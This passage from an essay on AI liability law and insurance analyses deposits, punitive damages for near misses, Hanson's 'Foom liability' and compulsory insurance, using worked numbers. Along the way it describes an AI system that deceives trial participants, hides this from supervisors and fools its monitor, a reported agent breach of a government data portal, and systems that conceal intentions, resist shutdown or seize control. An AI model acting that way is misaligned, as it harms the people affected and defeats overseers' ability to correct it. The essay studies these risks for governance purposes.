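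Tan's account of the deposit is also inconsistent. In his text, a leader that deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the deposit, even if no harm occurs. In his formula, the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a probability of one tenth in the example. If the leader is certain to lose the money, a deposit of 40, one tenth of what the formula requires, is enough to raise the threshold to 55.6. Because the leader pays before any harm occurs, such a deposit can also deter it from risking extinction. But the state must know π to set the right amount, whereas liability for actual harm requires it to know only the harm. A leader that obtains the certificate forfeits nothing, so the result depends on how strict and accurate the certifier is.

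If payment depends on harm, the amounts required for the worst disasters are far more than anyone could pay. A liability of 400 is about seven times what the AGI is worth at society's threshold. Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2*D* for global ruin, and treats the rule as a guide to direction, meaning that a leader with more to lose deploys later. He adds that a leader cannot tell beforehand whether an unsafe system would cause a survivable disaster or extinction, so a deposit that deters it from risking the first also deters it from risking the second. This argument holds only if the same flaw would cause both.

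### Which risks the research reduces

A developer also decides what its safety researchers work on, and liability can reward some of that work much more than the rest. Chen and Hua study this choice for partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026). In their model, AI errors and user errors both cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties. The AI may also pose an extreme risk, with harm too large for full liability to be practical.

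Chen and Hua find that raising damages for ordinary AI accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if it also reduces safety research. A well-designed liability rule can produce both the right level of autonomy and the right amount of "balanced" research, meaning research that lowers the AI's risks in general. The rule cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk. The published version adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

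A simplified calculation for the firm with $200bn in assets shows how this can happen. Under basic care, its catastrophe risk costs society $10bn a year, of which the firm expects to pay $2bn. Suppose its products also cause $4bn a year of ordinary accidents, for which it pays in full. It then bears $6bn of a total expected harm of $14bn. If courts tripled the damages for ordinary accidents, it would pay $12bn for those and $2bn for the catastrophe risk, which together equal the total harm. The table compares three research projects:

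| Effect of the project | Saving to society per year | Saving to the firm, ordinary damages | Saving to the firm, triple damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $7bn | $3bn | $7bn |
| Halves ordinary accidents only | $2bn | $2bn | $6bn |
| Halves the catastrophe risk only | $5bn | $1bn | $1bn |

Triple damages give the firm the right incentive to do research that halves both risks. Because the two risks fall in the same proportion, ordinary accidents, which a court can observe and a firm can pay for, serve as a measure of the danger that it cannot pay for. The same reasoning applies to autonomy if it raises both risks together. Suppose a more autonomous product would earn the firm another $5bn a year but increase both kinds of harm by half, at a cost to society of $7bn. The firm would launch it under ordinary damages, which would rise by $3bn, but not under triple damages, which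 would rise by $7bn.

If research affects only the catastrophe risk, a firm's ordinary accidents do not show how much its research has reduced that risk. The last project costs $3bn and would save society $5bn, but it would save the firm only $1bn whatever the damages for ordinary accidents are, so the firm will not fund it. Triple damages may draw researchers away from the extreme risk, because the firm would pay up to $6bn to prevent $2bn of ordinary harm. A regulator could order the $3bn project and leave society $2bn better off, provided it knew that the project would work. The result also assumes that the firm cannot pay the full damages for a catastrophe. A firm with $1,000bn in assets would itself save $5bn from the project and would carry it out without an order.

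The benefit of higher damages for advanced AI therefore depends on how closely the two kinds of risk are connected. Work that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably might well reduce both. Work to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon probably does little to prevent ordinary accidents, so extra damages for those accidents would give a firm little reason to fund it. According to Hua's (2024) seminar abstract for *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the best liabilities for AI and for human users differ even when the two cause identical losses. This is consistent with the model, in which only the AI brings an extreme risk.

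### Research that uncovers danger

Some research reveals how dangerous a product is without itself making it safer. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of tort liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Society depends heavily on developers to find these risks, so he considers liability alone partly perverse.

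Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a similar problem with fines. A firm divides fixed resources between developing a product and looking for harms, and everyone learns what it finds. The regulator acts only once the product is on sale, and can impose a fine only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows the product while its harm is unknown, so discovering the harm only gets the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator allows the product only once the harm is known, and then sets a fine that takes all the profit, so the firm again gains nothing by looking.

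This result depends on the assumptions that the firm cannot fix the product after finding a flaw and that it pays only if someone proves the harm. Under strict liability, ignorance does not protect the firm, and an early discovery may save it money. Figueroa and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Shavell which shows that strict liability can motivate firms to learn about harm. Ramakrishnan's worry is more serious under negligence, where a firm's own findings can count against it. It also applies to some extent under strict liability if victims need those findings to prove that the firm caused their losses.

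When firms compete for a whole market, Figueroa and colleagues find that each does less research into possible harm than a monopolist would, because diverting resources to it could lose the firm the market. The chance that at least one firm finds the harm may still be higher. For example, if a monopolist has a 10% chance of finding it and two competitors each have an independent 6% chance, at least one competitor finds it 11.6% of the time. Competition is more likely to raise the overall chance when luck largely decides who wins, since a firm then gives up less by diverting resources. If the winner is easier to predict, competition reduces the firms' combined research and leaves more of the work to the regulator.

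### Research that helps rivals

A firm that makes a safety discovery often cannot keep all the benefit, because rivals can copy the discovery. Economists call the benefits that go to others spillovers. Trout argues that spillovers, together with high upfront costs, lead AI firms to do too little safety research.

Suppose five AI firms each take moderate care and could each pay for a catastrophe in full. A research programme costing $2bn a year would lower each firm's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save each firm $1bn a year in expected damages, or $5bn in total. Even under perfect strict liability, no firm would fund the programme alone, because each firm pays only for the catastrophes it causes and so would spend $2bn to save $1bn. The firms could share the cost at $0.4bn each, though each would prefer the others to pay. A public subsidy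 could also fund the programme.

Racing firms have a further reason to keep a discovery secret if it would let a rival launch sooner. But a catastrophe would harm both firms, which gives each a reason to share research that makes its rival safer. In Tan's example, each player loses 200 if the other deploys an unsafe AGI. Although this loss cancels out of the decision to deploy, it still affects the decision to share research. If the rival is going to deploy first, giving it research that raises its probability of safety from 0.85 to 0.9 reduces the donor's expected loss by 10.

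### The most optimistic firm moves first

Tan's basic model gives both players the same probability of safety. If a player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, *D* returns to the calculation and hurries it along. With no share for the follower, its threshold becomes

(*I* − *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)) / π<sub>self</sub>

A player that puts its own probability of safety at 0.92 and its rival's at 0.9 will deploy AGI at a value of 6.5 instead of 11.1. If it puts its own at 0.95, the threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy a worthless AGI just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. This motive grows with the size of the disaster the player fears. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of several leading AI companies have justified racing in these terms. They may be right about their own safety, but at most one company can be safer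 than all the others.

The firms may also disagree about how safe the technology is in general. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits or underestimates the risk tends to act first. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. More firms make it worse, because the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually further from the truth than the most optimistic of two. Trout thinks the AI industry is prone to such errors because it is young and has many start-ups with overconfident founders.

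Liability does not correct a firm's mistaken estimate of risk, because the firm still acts on that estimate. Suppose the true probability of safety is 0.9 and the leading firm owes 400 if it deploys an unsafe AGI. If it estimates the probability correctly, it waits until the AGI is worth 55.6. If its estimate is 0.86, it waits until the AGI is worth 76.7. If its estimate is 0.94, it deploys when the AGI is worth 36.2, at which point the expected loss to society is still about 17.

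Under prize sharing, deployment depends much less on what the firms believe. If the loser gets 40% of the prize, the most optimistic of these firms deploys at 53.2 and the most pessimistic at 58.1. But the official who sets the share must estimate the risk instead. If the official also puts the probability of safety at 0.94, the formula gives a share of about 35%, and even a firm with the correct estimate will deploy at 37.8.

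## Damages for near misses

A firm cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, but it may be able to pay for a smaller accident that the same system causes first. Weil wants courts to use such accidents to charge firms for the larger risk through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If a court found that such an accident could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, it would add a sum for the risk the firm had taken.

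Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, hides this from its human supervisors, and fools the weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so the court awards $10m in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average, an expected loss of $2bn. It therefore awards another $2bn in punitive damages, or $20m per participant.

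The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but it could not have been confident that any failure would be this limited. A different system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil wants the developer to pay for the danger it created by deploying the system, regardless of how much harm resulted.

### Dividing the charge among the victims

Weil gives his formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

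*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, which is $2bn in the trial. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm expected from that conduct. In the trial, *C*<sub>P</sub> is one hundredth of *C*<sub>T</sub>.

The last two terms are elasticities, which measure how much the uninsurable risk falls when the firm takes precautions against a smaller harm. If the precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all payable harms.

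Suppose the trial system also made billing errors that cost other people $10m, and that the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the errors. The average elasticity is then 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67bn in punitive damages, and the victims of the billing errors would share $0.33bn. Deception carries higher damages because a system that deceives people is closer to one that could cause a catastrophe, so the firm has more reason to prevent deception than billing errors.

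But the elasticities only determine each plaintiff's share of *N*. If every payable harm had an elasticity of 0.2, every ratio would be 1 and the firm would still owe $2bn, even though preventing those harms would do little to prevent the catastrophe.

Weil is also unclear about *C*<sub>T</sub>. He defines it as the harm expected beforehand, but suggests that a court could add up the harm the system has done. Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the $10m of harm. The harm expected beforehand was $1m, so the formula gives each participant $200m instead of $20m. Deterrence requires the larger figure, because the firm pays in only one case out of ten. If each received $20m, the firm would expect to pay only $200m for a $2bn risk.

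### What the AI firm would pay

In the running example, suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe at every level of care, and the firm pays $100bn for each near miss.

| Level of care | Yearly probability of a near miss | Expected charge per year | Cost of care per year | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | $10bn | $0 | $10bn |
| Moderate | 4% | $4bn | $2bn | $6bn |
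| High | 0.5% | $0.5bn | $5bn | $5.5bn |

The firm's total expected costs match the costs to society, so it chooses high care. A firm with $200bn can pay the $100bn charge, but it would choose basic care under ordinary damages. Strictly, $100bn is slightly too high, because the firm would also lose its own $200bn in a catastrophe. If the court counted only the $800bn that nobody could pay, it would charge $80bn, and the firm's total expected costs would again be $10bn, $6bn and $5.5bn.

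The method works only if near misses are common enough compared with catastrophes. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. At ten near misses per catastrophe, a firm with $200bn could pay damages covering a catastrophe of up to $2,000bn. With only two, the damages for a $1,000bn catastrophe would be $500bn per near miss, and the firm would again be judgment-proof.

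Each payment also leaves the firm with less to lose. After one $100bn charge it has $100bn left, and a second such charge bankrupts it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may take further risks while the case is in court, hoping to earn enough to survive. A large near-miss award could have the same effect on a firm already in financial trouble.

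### Preventing or hiding the near misses

Suppose the firm can spend $1bn a year on preventing or hiding visible near misses. This cuts their probability from 10% to 0.5% but leaves that of catastrophe at 1%. The firm then expects to pay $0.5bn in charges, so its total cost is $1.5bn, compared with $5.5bn for high care. It will choose the $1bn programme, and society will still face an expected loss of $10bn a year.

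Weil describes a realistic version of this choice in his AXRP interview. Before release, a developer finds signs that its system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The cheapest response is to train away the specific behaviour testers noticed, which almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. The developer could also retrain an earlier version, or wait for better tools for understanding what happens inside the model. A charge for near misses is meant to make these more expensive responses worthwhile, but it may also make the cheapest one more attractive.

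The formula partly guards against a firm that makes near misses rarer without making the system safer. *N* depends on the catastrophe risk alone, so the firm should pay more for each near miss that remains. In the example, the charge would rise from $100bn to $2,000bn. But a firm with $200bn couldn't pay that in full. It would expect to pay only $1bn a year, bringing its total cost to $2bn, still well below $5.5bn. The court would also need to know that the catastrophe risk hasn't fallen, and a firm that has suppressed the visible failures will argue that it has.

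Lawmakers can do more about firms hiding near misses than about superficial fixes. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer which harms someone should pay extra damages if it did not discover and disclose the incident, or did not take reasonable steps to do so. He would also add damages for failing to employ independent investigators. Suppose the firm has a 9.5% chance each year of hiding near misses, and loses its entire $200bn whenever one comes to light. Hiding then costs more than high care if outsiders discover more than about 21% of the hidden incidents. Such a penalty would not deter a firm that had actually prevented the small accidents but ignored the large one.

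### Catastrophes without warning

A system that understood its situation might give no warning, and a court would then have no near miss to award damages for. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that smaller harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. Some systems will have narrow goals or short time horizons, like the one in the clinical trial. Others may try to seize control too early and fail, harming a few people in the attempt.

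Weil adds that the rule can work even if no near miss occurs, because a developer that expects to pay for near misses may take enough care to avoid them. But a developer that believes its systems are either harmless or able to hide their intentions perfectly will not expect to pay anything. The ratio of near misses to catastrophes may also fall as systems improve, since a more capable system would probably make fewer failed attempts. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

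### Putting a number on the risk

The award is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If the jury in the clinical-trial case put that probability at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2bn to $200m.

Weil thinks technical evaluations could help estimate *N*. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system could follow it, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. Suppose experts put the first at 20% and the second at 1%. Multiplying them gives 0.2%, so a $1tn catastrophe would add $2bn to *N*. The sum over all the routes tested would be a lower bound, because the evaluators might have missed some. Evaluators could also check whether the system deceives people, seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

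A court would need different evidence for the elasticities. Researchers could, for example, train a copy of the system to stop deceiving trial participants, then test whether it had also become less likely to sabotage its monitor. If deception fell by half and sabotage by a tenth, that would suggest an elasticity of about 0.2. The accuracy of this estimate would still depend on how well sabotage in a test predicts a real catastrophe.

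Weil argues that a jury can estimate the risk better than a regulator could have before release, because the jury has seen how the system failed. But he also says *N* should be the estimate that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system. The jury may use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate and as evidence of what the developer should have known, but it may not raise the probability simply because an accident happened. This restriction reduces the jury's advantage over a regulator.

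Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, since a firm responds to what it expects to pay. That is true only if the firm can afford the largest awards. Suppose the correct award for a near miss is $100bn, but one jury in ten awards $1,000bn and the others award nothing. The average award is correct, but a firm with only $200bn expects to pay $20bn, so it has too little reason to take care.

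### A noisy signal to firms

Trout's main doubt is that the threat of such awards sends firms a "very oblique and noisy signal". He suggests that firms may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose that spending $0.5bn a year on lawyers halves every award. High care without the lawyers costs the firm $5.5bn. Moderate care with them costs $4.5bn ($2bn for care, $2bn in expected awards and $0.5bn in fees). The firm therefore hires the lawyers and takes only moderate care.

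A firm taking high care would also face a near miss only once in 200 years on average, so its managers would have little experience of damages awards and would have to rely on forecasts of what courts might do. Trout prefers a compulsory government scheme with fees based on surveys of experts, so that developers would know in advance what their risks cost. Weil proposes that legislators state the liability rules before the first case arises. This would remove doubt about whether a firm could owe punitive damages, but not about how much it could owe.

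A simpler formula would make the amount easier to predict. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in *Foom Liability*, a blog post that Weil cites as a forerunner of his own idea. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control. Hanson reasons that for every disaster of this kind there should be many near misses, in which the system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners but fails. He would impose strict liability for these, with total damages of

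*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*n*</sup>

*H* is the harm to the victims, and legislators choose *M*, a sum above zero, and *F*, a number above one. The exponent *n* is the number of eight possible conditions that helped to cause the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, underwent a large change in values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

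In the clinical trial, *H* is $10m. If *M* is also $10m and *F* is 3, four conditions give damages of $1.62bn, which is close to Weil's figure. The four might be agency, a wide range of tasks, deception and negligent monitoring. But the owners could argue that they were not negligent, because the system fooled a monitor they had installed. If the jury agreed, the damages would fall to $540m. If it instead found a fifth condition, they would rise to $4.86bn.

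Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and many of them are matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot of discretion. Hanson's damages also follow the actual risk only loosely. But a firm can see in advance that better monitoring would cut its damages to a third, which gives it some reason to look for problems. And because the sum *M* is fixed, the firm still pays a lot for a very close call when the victims suffer little harm. Weil would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could estimate more easily, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to write a good one.

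Large awards could also tempt people to provoke a near miss, since a $100,000 injury might bring a payment of $20m. Deterrence depends only on what the firm pays, so the victim doesn't have to receive all of the money. Hanson would pay most of the excess to a much wider group of people, and Weil suggests that plaintiffs might not receive all of the punitive damages.

### Limits in American law

American courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil says this standard roughly amounts to very serious negligence, and expects that most AI cases would not meet it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times as large as compensation. Weil says courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, although some precedents support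 them.

The recklessness requirement gives developers another reason not to investigate their own risks. Ramakrishnan notes that existing law might well allow punitive damages if a plaintiff proves that a developer knew of a highly significant risk and released the model anyway.

Weil replies that the main purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that ordinary compensation would not deter enough, and that this can be necessary even when the defendant was not reckless. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument about defendants who often avoid being sued. If only one victim in four brings a case, damages of four times the harm give the defendant the right incentive. Courts did not adopt their approach, and Weil doubts that they will adopt his. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, and a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving firms fair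 notice. But Weil concedes that legislators who change liability rules almost always make it harder to sue. Trout adds that the change would affect all of tort law, not only AI cases.

Courts also set damages for death too low. In most American states, relatives can claim for their own losses, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but he would still change the law to include the value of the life itself, which American regulators put at about $10m.

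### A test case from 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the intrusion until September and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

Damages would mainly cover the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal. Even that cost might be hard to recover in an American court. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend money on protection. He concludes that American tort law currently offers the owner no remedy, though he thinks courts could create one by borrowing from federal anti-hacking law. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, a law firm's commentary on an OpenAI incident, predicts that courts will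 not excuse a company because "the AI did it" and will instead consider duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. These all concern actual harm, but under Weil's proposal a court would have to measure harm that did not occur.

The breach shows that the agent could enter at least one real government system and that its safeguards did not stop it. A larger breach, such as the theft of millions of health records, would not count towards *N* if it cost $20bn, because a developer with $200bn could pay for it. A plaintiff would have to show that the same agent might have caused something far worse, such as a long failure of a national power grid. Showing this would require testing whether the agent could break into such systems, whether it would do so when given an ordinary task, and whether the fault behind the Medicare breach would make this more likely.

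Suppose the response to the breach cost $5m. If experts put the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at one in a million, the formula adds only $1m in punitive damages. If they put it at one in 10,000, the formula adds $100m. The known facts of the breach do not show which estimate is more accurate.

Ramakrishnan's penalty for failing to disclose an incident would be easier to apply because a court would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The court would have to establish when OpenAI discovered the breach, or should have discovered it, and when OpenAI told the Australian government. It could establish these dates from company records and correspondence.

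## Compulsory insurance

A firm pays damages for a near miss only if one occurs, but it pays an insurance premium every year. Suppose the law made the AI firm insure against the whole $1,000bn catastrophe, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $10bn a year under basic care, $4bn under moderate care and $0.5bn under high care. Adding the cost of care brings the firm's totals to $10bn, $6bn and $5.5bn, the same as society's, so the firm would choose high care. A firm with $200bn can afford any of these premiums, although it could not pay for the catastrophe itself.

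A risk-priced premium rises and falls with the insured firm's level of risk. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argue that such premiums, tied to safety standards and certification, could give AI developers a financial reason to put safety first. They propose making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI.

### Why the firm will not insure by choice

Without insurance, the firm with $200bn takes basic care and expects to lose $2bn a year. With full cover, it would spend at least $5.5bn. Most of the extra money would pay for harm that the victims now bear, so the firm has no reason to spend it.

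A smaller policy would not help the firm either. If it bought $100bn of cover, the victims of a catastrophe would still have $900bn in unpaid claims and would take everything the firm owned. Cover would protect the firm's own money only if it exceeded $800bn. Trout therefore concludes that a judgment-proof firm will insure against such losses only if the law requires it to.

If the premium depends on how much care the firm takes, each dollar of compulsory cover affects the firm's choice of care as much as a dollar of its own assets. The firm therefore takes moderate care once its assets and cover together exceed about $333bn, and high care once they exceed about $857bn, the same thresholds that applied to assets alone. The table gives the yearly total of the cost of care, the premium and expected losses for the firm with $200bn in assets.

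| Insurance | Basic care | Moderate care | High care | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2bn | $2.8bn | $5.1bn | Basic |
| $100bn, priced by care | $3bn | $3.2bn | $5.15bn | Basic |
| $150bn, priced by care | $3.5bn | $3.4bn | $5.18bn | Moderate |
| $700bn, priced by care | $9bn | $5.6bn | $5.45bn | High |
| $1,000bn, priced by care | $10bn | $6bn | $5.5bn | High |
| $1,000bn, flat price | $10bn | $12bn | $15bn | Basic |

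A mandate of $100bn would be enormous by the standards of the insurance industry, yet it would leave this firm at basic care.

In the last row, the insurer cannot observe the firm's care. It must charge the same price whatever the firm does, so the firm saves nothing by being careful. The insurer foresees this and charges $10bn. The firm with $200bn was already at the lowest level of care, so the policy does not change its care. A firm with $900bn would choose high care if uninsured, but full cover at a flat price would move it to basic care, raising the yearly probability of catastrophe from 0.05% to 1%.

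The insurer can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with only $50bn in capital would expect to pay out no more than $0.5bn a year on the full policy, even under basic care. It could sell the policy for $0.6bn and make a profit, although the policy ought to cost $10bn. A mandate therefore works only if the state also checks that insurers can pay their claims.

### How insurers influence a firm's conduct

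One way insurers can limit moral hazard is a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the insured firm pays itself. Under a flat-priced policy, a deductible above $857bn would restore high care in a firm rich enough to pay it. The firm with $200bn could not pay a deductible large enough to produce even moderate care. Deductibles therefore work best for the firms that least need outside discipline. To limit moral hazard at a poorer firm, the insurer has to find out what the firm is doing.

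It can do this through audits and monitoring. Car insurers record how people drive, and nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power stations. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became another 30% safer.

An AI developer would be harder to audit. Suppose the firm has full cover and says it takes high care, so the insurer charges $0.5bn. If an audit finds less care, the firm must pay the correct premium for that year. A firm that takes basic care saves $5bn and risks a further charge of $9.5bn, so the audit deters it if the chance of detection exceeds about 53%. A firm that takes moderate care saves $3bn and risks a further charge of only $3.5bn, so the chance must exceed about 86%. The insurer could add a penalty to make up for weaker audits, but it would still need to tell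 moderate care from high care, which is a much finer distinction than spotting a firm that does nothing.

An insurer can also make particular precautions a condition of cover, without working out what each one is worth. Many cyber insurers, for example, insist that customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise demand protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads.

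If the firm breaks a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay the claim, but this threat is a weak deterrent against catastrophic risk. A firm that promised high care and took basic care would save $5bn a year, while the 1% chance of losing its own $200bn would cost it only $2bn a year on average. The refusal would also leave the victims with almost nothing. Threatening to withdraw cover before a catastrophe is a stronger deterrent, because under a mandate the firm could not operate without insurance. If the firm earned $20bn a year, a one-in-four chance of having to close for a year would cancel out the $5bn saving. But this power would make the insurer almost a licensing authority, and it could shut down a valuable business by mistake.

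Insurers sometimes pay for safety research as well. American car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. A single insurer covering all five firms in the earlier example would save $5bn a year in expected claims, so it would fund the $2bn programme that no firm would pay for alone. If each firm had a different insurer, the insurers would face the same problem as the firms. A rival that had paid for none of the research could also offer the safer firms lower premiums.

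### When these efforts outweigh moral hazard

Scholars have collected many cases in which insurers reduced accidents and many in which they did not. In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to explain the difference. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect", compared with liability and the market alone, when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their coverage creates.

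Trout first considers how badly firms' incentives were distorted before they bought insurance. If a firm already takes the best level of care, as the firm with $900bn does under strict liability, insurers can only leave its conduct unchanged or make it worse. They have a lot of room to improve the conduct of the firm with $200bn. Trout thinks the same is true of frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable AI models, because racing, research spillovers and overconfidence add to the distortion from limited wealth. An insurer does not gain market share when a developer launches early, and the law requires insurers to hold capital against rare losses.

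How much of this potential insurers realise depends partly on the size and number of their customers. An insurer will spend more on inspecting one firm with a large policy than on a thousand firms with small ones, because each inspection costs money. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100m get a disproportionate share of attention.

Whether insurance makes firms more careful also depends on the kind of loss. For small, frequent losses, an insurer entering a new market can sell limited policies and learn from the claims. It cannot learn this way about a loss that might bankrupt it, so it must study the causes in advance or stay out of the market. Trout finds that studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against minor, frequent pollution has sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to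 have made them more careful. Insurers have done poorly with harms that appear long after their causes. Asbestos, for example, made people ill decades after exposure, when a higher premium could no longer change what the responsible company had done.

Specialised insurers tend to prevent losses better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best record. Trout also favours a concentrated market, since a dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit of its own research. But he warns that negligence law, unlike strict liability, could let a single insurer covering the whole industry reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts often judge reasonable care by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry.

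### Trout's narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares two possible laws. Under the worse one, many developers and users of AI must insure against a wide range of harms, with limits of about $100m. Several insurers would compete for this business, and they would mostly wait for claims to learn what the risks were. They would probably exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If the law required them to cover catastrophes, that cover would be a small part of a general policy, and no institution would specialise in preventing catastrophes.

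His preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. It would require at least $2bn of cover and forbid insurers from excluding losses such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength so that they would not themselves be judgment-proof.

The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by one firm to cover only that firm's risks. Many large companies use them to satisfy insurance requirements. When the AI firm pays a premium to its captive, the money stays within the group. If the firm moves $100bn of its $200bn into a captive that then issues a $100bn policy, the group still has $200bn to lose and still chooses basic care. Trout adds that a captive is too dependent on its parent to restrain it and does nothing to coordinate research across the industry.

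He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500m. Insurers told him that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. The government could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they did not, make insurance companies offer the cover jointly. The American nuclear industry has used both kinds of institution.

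But $2bn is small compared with the amounts in the running example. If accurately priced, $2bn of cover against the $1,000bn catastrophe would cost the firm $20m a year under basic care, $8m under moderate care and $1m under high care. The firm would not spend $5bn on care to save $19m in premiums. In this example, the mandate could change the firm's conduct only through the insurer's conditions, inspections and research, or by making the firm more careful about smaller disasters with the same causes.

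Trout suggests that beyond some level of damage, larger losses no longer lead insurers or developers to make much more effort. If so, a few billion dollars of coverage might be enough for most of the benefit. However, he does not estimate that level. An insurer that can lose at most $2bn has limited reason to spend heavily on preventing a $1tn loss.

Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that prices and covers AI risks. He says that he completed the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it. Compulsory insurance would probably bring work to companies like AIUC, but the dedicated mutual he prefers might compete with them.

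### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The closest parallel to a mandate for judgment-proof AI firms is a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for environmental damage that exceeded their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on each producer's ability to pay and its safety record. If small producers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for accidents, the law should have affected them most.

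*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and it may have been doing society more harm than good.

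This is good evidence that compulsory cover can lead firms both to take more care and to do less of a risky activity. It is less clear that moving business to the largest firms would make AI safer, because the largest developers may also train the most dangerous models. The Texas insurers could also consult a producer's record of past accidents, but no AI developer has a record of catastrophes for insurers to consult.

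Financial requirements did not solve the whole problem in Texas either. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a later wave of bankruptcies and abandoned wells, in which 31 companies worth more than $50bn filed for bankruptcy in a single year. The state required companies to post bonds but based the amount on the number of wells they had, and campaigners feared that taxpayers would pay for much of the clean-up.

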